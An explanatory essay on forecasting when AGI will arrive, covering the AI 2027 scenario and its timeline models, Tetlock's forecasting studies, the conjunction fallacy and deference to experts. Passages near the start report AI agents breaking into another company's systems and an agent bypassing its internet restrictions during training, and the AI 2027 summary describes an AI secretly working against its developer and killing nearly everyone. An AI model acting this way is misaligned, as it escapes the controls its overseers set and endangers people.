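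A recommendation can look like a forecast too. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes *AI 2040*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The proposal is for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task) until 2040. The group's Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that would probably not listen. Someone who knew only the two titles might mistake the recommendation for a forecast and conclude that the group had moved its date back by 13 years.

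### The pauses and talks of 2026

In August 2026, a month after its AI agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent bypassed the restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused other training and testing of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, and said it would resume only once it was confident in its new safeguards (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

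That same month the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither country agreed to slow down. Within days, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

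The direct delay from pauses like these is small. Ruth gives every year of work the same chance of a breakthrough, so if all AI development worldwide stopped for six months, she would lower her probability for 2035 only from 50% to 48%. OpenAI's first pause was far shorter and covered one kind of training at one company.

The pauses matter more as evidence of how companies behave. A forecaster who believed that competition would stop any leading company from pausing should now think short pauses after an incident more likely. The evidence for a long international halt is much weaker, because the two governments have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. Ruth might raise her probability of a treaty from 5% to 7%, but she shouldn't forecast as if one existed. The pauses also mean that the condition "as fast as is technically feasible", read strictly, has already failed. It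 is usable only if read more loosely, for example as "without a substantial slowdown".

### How accurate political forecasts are

In the best-known test of political forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates over nearly two decades from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most questions had three possible outcomes: no change, more of something, or less of it. On average, the experts did little better than a rule that gave each outcome the same chance, and on some measures they did worse. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of those they called certain did not happen. Simple rules that extended recent trends did better than the average expert.

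Tetlock also used a questionnaire to sort the experts by how they thought. Using terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he called those who explained events through one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions "foxes". The foxes' forecasts were more accurate. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own specialities, perhaps because they knew enough to explain away evidence that didn't fit.

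Forecasters did better in later tournaments with shorter time horizons. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency paid several teams to forecast world events, mostly less than a year ahead. Tetlock's team recruited thousands of volunteers, gave some of them brief training in probability, and combined their forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records. According to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), the team beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The best 2% of volunteers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, mostly stayed well ahead in later years, so their success was not just luck.

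Tetlock and Gardner also write that the experts' accuracy in the earlier study fell towards chance on forecasts three to five years ahead. The decline varies by subject. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at judging which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at judging which borders would move.

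A forecast of AI in the 2030s therefore combines a technical estimate with political estimates of a kind people have usually made badly. An error in a political estimate affects the forecast only in proportion to the difference the event would make, which limits the damage. If Henrik's chance of disruption should have been 10%, his overall probability would be about 47%, and if it should have been 40%, it would be 36%. An error in the technical estimate can do more harm. If his technical estimate had been 30% instead of 50%, and a disruption removed the same share as before, his overall probability would have been about 25%.

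Tetlock's results also count against giving a political event a probability near zero or one. Someone who is certain that the race with China rules out any pause is reasoning like a hedgehog, and OpenAI's pauses are a small reason to doubt that claim. It helps to replace a broad question about "government intervention" with narrower ones that somebody can score within a year or two. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a question to its panel about when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Ruth could learn something about the next few years from the answer, but not how governments will treat AI in 2035.

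### What a detailed story does to belief

Some people work out the politics by imagining a sequence of events instead of assigning probabilities. Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing while making it less likely, because the chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance of either one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often break this rule when the combination sounds more typical or more coherent than its parts.

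*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a congress on forecasting in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would completely suspend relations that year. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the invasion and suspension together, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

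No single analyst contradicted himself, because each saw only one of the statements. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a plausible route to a break that the first group had missed. In that case, the second group learned something from the story, and the error was the first group's failure to think of that route. A reader who finds a new route to an outcome believable should raise their estimate of the outcome's overall probability, then check that they still rate the particular story as less likely than the outcome.

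Counting may help with the check. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer holds that many errors of this kind disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins reviews this argument with some sympathy in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Ruth could picture 100 ways the next five years might go, then count how many include China stealing an American AI model, and in how many of those the theft starts an arms race. The second number can't be larger than the first, and counting makes this hard to overlook.

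Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought one more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. A second experiment, about a college football team's season, gave a similar result. Carroll proposed that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind. Both experiments used students and near-term events, so they don't show how much a long story about AI changes an adult reader's expectations, or for how long. Still, the results are a reason to imagine more than one outcome before settling on an estimate.

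In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky applies the conjunction rule to futurists. He takes a prediction about China and an arms race and asks how anyone can know that it will be China. He argues that each such detail needs its own evidence, and that a forecaster who has none should leave the detail out.

### *AI 2027* as a story and as a forecast

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, includes many specific political events in its scenario. China brings its AI researchers together under state direction in mid-2026, and in February 2027 its spies steal the best model of OpenBrain, a fictional American company. The United States responds with cyberattacks. OpenBrain's AI systems take over more and more of its research, and by the autumn one of them is secretly working against the company. Somebody leaks the warning signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and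 executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down for a few months, switch to a safer way of building AI and keep control of it.

The writers described AI 2027 as their best guess and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy. They also called the task impossible, comparing it to predicting the course of a third world war, and thought the leap in 2027 from AI that does most of an engineer's job to AI that surpasses everyone could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the final text, suggested on Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he expected events to move more slowly. Readers were understandably unsure whether they had been given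 a best guess or a fast scenario.

Lifland explained the method in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. The group tried to write what it thought most likely on the largest points, such as timing, the AI's hostility and the government's involvement. It then filled in details it knew were individually improbable. Lifland recalled giving the AI's particular goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He puts the chance that a hostile AI would kill everyone below 50%, although this happens in the ending the group considered more likely.

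A scenario made up only of the most likely events would instead have been too calm. Lifland supposed that something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three. Lifland thinks the group probably included too few of these events. A reader can therefore expect about as many shocks as the scenario contains without expecting any particular one.

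The scenario reached far more people than the group expected, including Vice President JD Vance, and many took it as a prediction about a specific year. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* among the publications that implied the writers had been confident about 2027. The *Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". The writers had stated their uncertainty several times, and in November 2025 they added a note near the top saying they didn't know when AGI would come. But the title gave a year, and Lifland accepts that it contributed to the fixation on 2027. He says the group wrote two endings partly to avoid seeming too sure of one outcome. The second ending could not correct the impression about the date, because both endings follow the same story up to the autumn of 2027.

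Lifland's main defence of the format is that a concrete story gives people something to disagree with. The writers also learned from writing one. They tried for some time to write a hopeful ending in which the world slows down long enough to make AI safe, even if that takes more than two or three months. They could not find a believable version, because it required more cooperation between the countries involved than they thought realistic. The writers noticed that their published hopeful ending therefore assumes a short pause is enough, which they might never have noticed if they had only estimated the probability of a good outcome.

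The group also runs the story as a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 players, who take over in April 2027, just after the theft. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, that is the last point in the scenario that feels anything like a robust prediction, because governments may then consider extreme moves. All of the more than 30 runs included cyberattacks. China invaded Taiwan in some, and a few ended in a world war, but most still ended with superintelligence. These frequencies reflect the players and the rules, so they can't serve as probabilities of real events. Still, someone who has seen several runs is less likely to mistake one of them for the forecast.

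The defence has worked less well among readers. The group offered $2,500 for good alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few people built on the story. The criticisms he singled out as useful were about the quantitative model behind the dates, not the plot.

The detail did make it possible to grade the scenario. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues compared it with what had happened and judged the section on early 2026, about AI taking over coding, to be very close. The section on mid-2026 was further off, because they saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects or made computing power for AI a national priority. This is only one case, and the writers were grading their own work, but within 15 months of publication the political part had gone wrong, while the technical part was only somewhat behind schedule.

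## Explicit reasoning and when to trust it

Explicit reasoning is conscious reasoning whose premises and steps a person can state in words or numbers, so anyone can inspect them. *AI 2027*, for example, came with the calculations behind its dates, so readers could check the reasoning as well as the results. Henrik reasons explicitly when he says that AGI needs new power stations, that nobody can finish those stations before 2030, and that AGI is therefore unlikely before then. A friend who thinks gas turbines could supply the power sooner can see which premise to dispute.

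An intuition is a conclusion that a person reaches without knowing how. It may be a first impression or a judgement formed over years of reading and thinking, and "trust your gut" is much better advice in the second case. Thinking slowly doesn't make reasoning explicit. Ruth could think about AI for a whole weekend and end up sure of 2035 with no idea why, while Henrik's explicit inference takes a few seconds.

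Explicit reasoning is also easy to confuse with justification after the fact. If Ruth settles on 2035 and then looks for reasons, her list may look exactly like an argument that led her to that date. She can test each reason by supposing it is false and checking whether her date changes. If she would still say 2035 after learning that chips had stopped improving, her belief did not depend on chips.

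### The fear of reasoning oneself into error

People avoid thinking about some subjects because the answer might be unpleasant. In *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* (2010), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Anna Salamon describes another fear, that thinking will lead to a false answer. Believers may refuse to question their religion for fear of losing a true faith. Salamon says she hesitates to think about the argument that we live in a computer simulation, because she might become disoriented. She uses the term "Ostrich Theory" for the idea that people act more sensibly when they don't think further.

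She grants that there is evidence for the theory. Her examples of people whose theorizing made their actions worse include most early Communists and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed people in a bombing campaign against industrial society. She thinks Kaczynski's beliefs were about as crazy as most people's, but he acted on his. People act mostly out of habit, emotion and imitation, which protects them from their own theories. A commenter on the essay objected that her examples show people putting ideals above personal gain, so the fault lay in their values, not their reasoning. That may be true of Kaczynski, but it doesn't apply to another of her examples, the person who bets their life savings on an election because they feel 99% sure of the result.

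Salamon suggests learning where reasoning tends to fail. She compares reasoning to a friend who is often wrong, but whose advice is harmless to anyone who knows his weaknesses. She concedes in a footnote that, according to some studies, people are bad at discounting such a friend's advice.

She recommends five habits to make reasoning safer:

- Compare track records, and keep a custom that works better than a fresh theory, even if nobody can explain why it works.
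- Assume that the best available model contains errors. Make the same prediction from several angles, search hard for evidence against it, and build fallbacks into any plan.
- Distrust beliefs that swing with the latest book or conversation.
- Keep asking what you concretely expect to see, as well as what your theory implies, since either may be the wiser guide.
- Let ordinary wants set some of your priorities. People who adopt a grand goal that isn't really theirs tend to lose motivation or to do things they dread.

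Suppose Ruth reads a persuasive essay and concludes that AGI will arrive in 2028. If she then asks herself whether her school will need teachers in 2030 and finds that she expects it will, she has discovered a conflict. Her picture of the school may be out of date, or she may have accepted a bad premise in the essay, so she has reason to investigate before she resigns. Salamon supports her advice with examples and experience, but cites no test of whether people who practise these habits judge better.

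### Arguments a reader cannot judge

Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, thinks most people are right to be warier than Salamon suggests. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. The book seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle only by reading other cranks, who were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted him and one another.

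His case rests on three premises:

- On an unfamiliar subject, a skilled advocate can make a false claim sound as convincing as a true one.
- If a reader finds true and false arguments equally convincing, being convinced is no evidence of truth.
- Acting on a false but convincing argument can do great harm, as when a clever engineer accepts an argument for terrorism.

Such a reader should therefore keep their earlier opinion or adopt the view of recognised experts, even if they can't find a flaw in the argument.

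The second premise follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. The reader divides how often true arguments convince them by how often false ones do, then multiplies their earlier odds on the claim by this ratio. Say Ruth gives a claim a 10% chance, and true arguments convince her 90% of the time. If false ones also convince her 90% of the time, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 10%. If false ones convince her only 45% of the time, the ratio is 2 and she should move to about 18%.

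The first premise is the weak point, because few people are completely unable to tell good arguments from bad in every field. Alexander himself trusts his own reason in most cases, except for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never learn this caution, since only they can discover that something basic and widely accepted is wrong.

Like ancient history, the timing of AI attracts many clever arguments that few readers can check. On ancient history, Alexander could defer to professors of archaeology, who broadly agreed. But the AI Futures Project points out that experts are nowhere near a consensus on AGI, and that most seem not to have thought much about forecasting it. Someone who refuses to hear any argument about AI still keeps whatever date they happened to pick up from friends or a newspaper, which also came from somebody's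 argument, so refusing doesn't make them neutral.

Readers can also let an argument change their beliefs without acting on it. If Ruth hears a good argument that she can't fault but can't fully check, she might raise her probability of AGI by 2030 from 23% to 30% and keep her job. The disasters in Alexander's essay happened to people who went straight from an argument to a drastic action.

### Reasons that did not produce the belief

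Experts pose the opposite problem, because their judgement may be better than any reasons they can give for it. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, searched through possible sequences of moves, which a person can follow step by step. It also used a neural network, trained on a huge number of games, to estimate how promising a position was, and nobody could state the reasons behind its estimates. Human experts seem to work similarly, combining steps they can describe with a trained sense that they can't.

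An expert pressed for reasons may give some that had little to do with the judgement. A critic can then refute them all without changing the expert's mind. It is worse if the expert gives in, because they may be abandoning a sound judgement over a poor defence of it. A Go master, for example, would play worse if she played only the moves she could best justify.

Experts can avoid this by describing where the intuition came from and how reliable it has been. Someone who doubts that a colleague would benefit from a productivity system might cite a half-remembered study, then back down when a friend calls the study weak. It would be more honest to say that the doubt comes from having met about a hundred similar people, and that such doubts have proved right more than half the time. The friend still can't inspect the intuition, but can decide how far to trust it.

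Forecasters of AGI have less evidence that their judgement is reliable. A Go player finds out within hours whether a judgement was good, but AGI has not yet arrived, so nobody has had feedback on when to expect it. At best, forecasters can cite their record on nearer events. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 account of its new model, Kokotajlo wrote that he had learned over a decade to trust his sense of where AI was heading. That sense clashed with the model. He mostly followed the model, but still gave some weight to his feeling that full automation of coding could not be more than five years away.

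### Long arguments

An argument can fail at any of its steps. If it has six independent premises and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or 26%. At 90% each, it is 53%. Salamon gives this as one reason theories people are "almost certain" of so often turn out to be wrong.

But this simple product is too low if the premises tend to be true or false together, as premises about avoiding war and avoiding depression do. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 75% chance that present training methods are broadly adequate. If they are, each of her six premises has a 95% chance of being true, and if they aren't, each has a 35% chance. Each premise still has an 80% chance of being true overall, but the chance that all six are true is 0.75 × 0.95⁶ + 0.25 × 0.35⁶, or about 55%, more than twice the simple product.

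If Ruth knew only that each premise had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. With premises at 90%, the range would be 40% to 90%. The individual probabilities narrow the range much less than multiplying them suggests, so the estimate depends mostly on how the premises are connected.

An estimate also has to include other routes to the conclusion. Suppose Ruth's six independent premises describe one route to AGI by 2035, and there is a 26% chance that all six are true. She thinks AGI would still have a 30% chance of arriving by then if at least one were false, so her overall probability is 26% + 74% × 30%, or 48%. Someone who wants a particular answer can lower the estimate by dividing the event into more necessary steps, or raise it by thinking of more routes. Readers can catch either trick if the steps are written down.

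### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on "biological anchors" was for several years the best-known explicit model of AI timing. She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain as a guide, and how fast developers' computing budgets would grow. She also estimated how fast better algorithms would make each unit of computation go further, and counted those gains as extra computation in a total called effective compute. In her model, transformative AI arrives when the largest affordable training run reaches the required effective compute. Her median estimate for that date was 2050.

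The required amount was the most uncertain input. One anchor was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. Another was the computation performed by all nervous systems over evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹. Even if effective compute grew tenfold every year, these two anchors would give dates 17 years apart. Cotra considered several anchors between them and weighted them by judgement. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough.

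Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept the brain-based requirement and added the effect of AI doing some of the research. The AI Futures Project reports that the model originally gave 2040 for AGI, but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data, because computing power and algorithms improved faster than Davidson expected. The group considers the record of brain-based forecasts surprisingly good, which seems generous. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the method in 1988 to predict AGI by 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. The forecasts from around 2000 that look best today, by Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, were for the late 2020s, so it is too early to know whether they were right.

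### The dispute over the *AI 2027* model

*AI 2027* based its forecast on METR's time horizons instead of the brain. It estimated the horizon an AI would need to be a "superhuman coder", far faster and cheaper than human programmers, and calculated when the trend would reach it. The required horizon was a matter of judgement, and the forecasters disagreed widely. Lifland's central estimate was ten years and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic's was six weeks.

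In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. His main target was a curve to which the forecasters gave about 40% probability. On this curve each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then the time for any number of doublings, however large, cannot exceed

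T + T(1 − α) + T(1 − α)² + … = T/α.

The model used 4.5 months for T and 0.1 for α, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months, whether it started at 15 minutes or a nanosecond. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The limit depends heavily on α. At 5% the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and at 20% after less than 23. Yet the original model fixed α at 10% while allowing many less important numbers to vary. titotal also found that METR's data could not justify the choice of curve. He fitted the group's curve and one of his own to the data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched it about equally well. By 2030 the group's curve gave an infinite horizon, while his gave a horizon of a few months. He then drew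 six curves that a determined forecaster could defend, on which the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never.

He also found that the group's write-up of its preferred method described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, but the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates instead. A graph the group had circulated as its prediction did not come from the model.

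Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, admitted that the graph was unrepresentative, dropped one of the arguments for the curve and paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes. He disagreed that a model should include only what the data support, arguing that AI forecasts would then leave out very important factors. He called the model the least bad one available and said that publishing it let people see and criticise the reasoning behind the scenario. He first said that the critique would not move the group's median much, but later revised this to say that it might.

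*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a third party's review of the dispute, traces much of the disagreement to how closely a model should match past data, and finds titotal too strict in places. Lifland is right that a plain exponential is also a choice, since it assumes doublings will never get easier or harder. But if forecasters choose both the curve and its settings by intuition, the result is mainly evidence of what they believe. That evidence is useful if they have good judgement, but it is not the independent support that the graphs and code appear to provide.

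Publishing the model's code still helped, because readers could change an assumption and rerun it, which they couldn't have done with a hunch. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, mentions that its writer had already run the simulation with the probability of the suspicious curve set to about zero. The group later found serious errors in its own model. Its next model put the superhuman coder three to five years later, and about two of those years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research along the way. The old version had not accounted for improvements getting harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated the early speed-up. titotal had already called the equation for that speed-up unjustified.

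### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published the replacement model in December 2025. It divides the progress of AI research into three stages. In the first, AI becomes able to do all of a company's coding. The model estimates when this will happen by extending METR's trend to the time horizon thought to be necessary, allowing for slower growth in computing power, help from AI, and each doubling of the horizon being easier than the last. In the second stage, AI gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them (its "research taste") until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human help, at a pace that depends on whether its research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

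The group runs the model thousands of times with different values for its inputs. Some inputs, such as past growth in computing power, come from data, and the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough to replace every programmer, or whether it would have to be 100 years.

The AI Futures Model depends more on whether horizon doublings become easier than on almost any other guess. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, counts 33 parameters in the model. Kwa found that this one could by itself move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. titotal had criticized the same kind of assumption in the older model. The effect was smaller with Kokotajlo's settings, where assuming steady doublings and changing nothing else made his date five years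 later, 2034.

The forecasters then adjust the results by hand. Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the automation of coding. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he had not found and possible shortages of training data. The last tenth of his distribution lay beyond 2085. These adjustments are explicit in that a reader can see their size and purpose, but no calculation shows that 18 months is the right allowance.

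Kwa built a model with only eight parameters to see whether the complexity was necessary. Its central equation is

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

Here S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is the speed at which it improves. L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. When AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice as much human labour. When AI does 99%, each remaining task gets a hundred times as much. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder. As C and S grow, f rises along an S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 100%.

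The median date at which AI can do 99% of AI research was late 2032. It depended mostly on β and on how fast better AI leads to more automation. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That is a strong claim for a model that took him about 15 hours. He could not test it on the past, because AI had automated very little research before 2025. He also took his parameter values partly from other timeline models, so his model could easily agree with them even if they were all wrong.

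In August 2026 the AI Futures group stopped relying mainly on horizons. Its favoured input is now coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In a simplified version of the forecast, the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until AI can replace the programmers altogether. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 required for replacement. The uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

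| Present uplift | Basis | Months until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, which METR thought biased downwards | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic's employees | 13 |

The range is still more than two and a half years, but the disagreement is now about something that an experiment can measure.

### What a single probability leaves out

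All these models produce probabilities, and some analysts think a probability is the wrong way to express such uncertainty. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that a single number mixes up randomness and ignorance. He imagines someone who has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. They might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, the share of stars among the faces they have seen. But the one star they have seen supports only 1/6, and because the three unseen faces could all have stars, the true chance could be as high as 4/6.

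Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the higher one Plausibility, terms from a mathematical theory of evidence. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. If C is the weight of evidence for the claim and N the weight against it, the probability is C/(C + N), which doesn't include ignorance.

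A forecaster who gives AI catastrophe a 25% probability might have C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance. Another with the same probability might have C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and almost total ignorance, which makes the Plausibility 99.7%. If the second forecaster then found a little more evidence of danger and raised C to 0.011, their probability would jump to 79%. Two people can also reach the same probability in different ways. Lohn mentions that forecasters worried about AI gave more weight to multi-step arguments than sceptics did, a difference that their probabilities alone would not show.

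The alternative also has problems when analysts combine opinions. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If they assign the rest to safety instead, one standard rule puts both figures at 4.2%, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that no rule is right in every case and that some results are paradoxical. Analysts still have to choose a rule, and their choice can affect the result more than the experts' opinions do.

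People can check probabilities against outcomes. If Ruth makes 100 forecasts at 70% and about 70 of them come true, her figures are reliable. If only 50 come true, she should become less confident. She can't test a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% this way, because almost any result is compatible with both. Lohn accepts that probabilities may be more accurate, since analysts have had more practice with them, and says his main aim is to communicate risk better. He would still ask for the probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

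Ruth could answer those questions without giving up her 50% forecast for AGI by 2035. She can't check that figure by waiting, because a single 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not AGI arrives by then. But she can score narrower forecasts, such as how many chips companies will buy next year.

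## Relying on other people's forecasts

Ruth has a full-time job, and other people have spent years studying AI. She could adopt the date they forecast instead of building her own model. This would be deference, which means moving toward a conclusion because of who holds it, without checking the argument. Everybody defers about medicines and bridges, and would be worse off if they didn't.

The argument for deferring about AGI has three premises:

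- Other people know more about the subject than Ruth does.
- When many of them make forecasts, their errors partly cancel, so the average is better than most of the individual forecasts.
- Ruth's own reasoning would add little to that average.

If all three are true, she will usually get closer to the right date by copying the average than by working one out.

### What AI researchers know about timing

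AI researchers know far more about AI than Ruth does, but the first premise is true only if that knowledge also helps them predict dates. In 2016, Katja Grace ran the first AI Impacts survey, in which 352 researchers estimated the dates of 32 milestones. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), compared their median dates with what had happened since. Six milestones had come earlier than the researchers expected, and six had come later or were overdue. The researchers had given the right year, 2023, for an AI that could write a high-school history essay.

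Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly different researchers, and this time their forecasts were poor. By 2023, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the median forecast. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had already happened when they answered. For example, they expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2027, but a program had beaten champions in 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five milestones that the researchers had put four to ten years away.

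Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for something hard but not impossible. Someone who did this in 2016 would be right about an event that happened in 2022, but wrong if they gave the same answer in 2022 about an event a few months away. The surveys partly fit this explanation. In the six years between them, the typical expected date moved three years later, about halfway between not moving at all, as it would if respondents kept to the same date, and moving six years, as it would if they kept giving the same number of years. The accuracy of the 2016 forecasts may therefore have been partly luck.

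The wording of the question also mattered. In 2016, the researchers' median dates were 2061 for "every task" and 2138 for "every occupation", an even wider gap than in the latest survey. Anyone who wants to defer to their forecasts has to choose between these answers. Many of the researchers worked on problems such as computer vision and may never have thought about the question before the survey.

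Deferring to a mathematician about a theorem is more justified than deferring to an AI researcher about when AGI will arrive. Other mathematicians can check a proof, so people who are often wrong about mathematics don't last long in the profession. AI researchers get this kind of correction about whether their systems work, but not about when AGI will arrive, so their expertise is mostly in building AI systems rather than in forecasting.

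The date of AGI depends on technical progress, investment and regulation, and nobody has a proven record in all three. That makes every forecast less reliable, including Ruth's, so it isn't a reason for her to trust her own forecast over other people's.

### Choosing whom to defer to

A person who defers to experts still has to choose which ones. Ruth could take November 2030 from Metaculus, 2042 from the AI researchers or 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. These forecasts use different definitions, but she would have to choose among the groups even if they had all answered the same question.

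Someone who chooses which group's forecasts to rely on is deciding what kind of evidence matters most. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, mainly on short-range political and economic questions. The heads of AI companies know about unpublished results, but they also benefit when investors think AGI is near. Machine-learning researchers have technical knowledge, and a prediction platform combines many people's forecasts and scores their accuracy.

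Metaculus has scored respectably on questions about AI. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened, by 1.25 points on all questions and 0.88 on those about AI. Its long-range forecasts have been less steady. The forecast for weakly general AI began at 2055, dropped to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, then rose by about 15 years before falling again in the spring of 2022. Someone who copied it throughout would have twice moved their own date by decades, possibly without knowing why.

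If Ruth really had no basis for choosing among the six forecasters, she might as well pick one at random and plan her career around that forecast. Averaging all six would be more sensible, but she would still have to use some judgement of her own to decide whose forecasts to include.

One way to judge forecasters is by their arguments. This is partly circular, because Ruth would be using her own view of AI to choose the people who are supposed to correct it. But she can check some of their points herself, and a forecaster who gets those right is more likely to be right about the rest.

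Following whoever gets the most attention is a poor way to choose a forecast. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that the highest of many independent estimates tends to be above the true value, and that the gap grows with the number of people estimating. Similarly, the lowest estimate tends to fall further below the true value as more people estimate. If a thousand people forecast when AGI will arrive, the earliest date is probably too early even if the average is exactly right, and a newspaper is more likely to print the earliest date than the average.

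### How far errors cancel

Condorcet's jury theorem gives the second premise a mathematical basis. If each member of a group is more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are unrelated, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. When each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

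AI forecasters' errors are related because they look at the same METR chart, read the same few writers and sometimes borrow one another's assumptions, as Kwa did when he took parameter values from other timeline models. If METR's tasks are misleading, thousands of people will be wrong in the same direction, and averaging their forecasts won't remove the shared error.

Suppose that n forecasts are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. If σ² is the expected squared error of one forecast, the expected squared error of the average is

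σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

For independent forecasts r is zero, which leaves σ²/n. The correlated group is therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent forecasters. This number is the effective sample size:

n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

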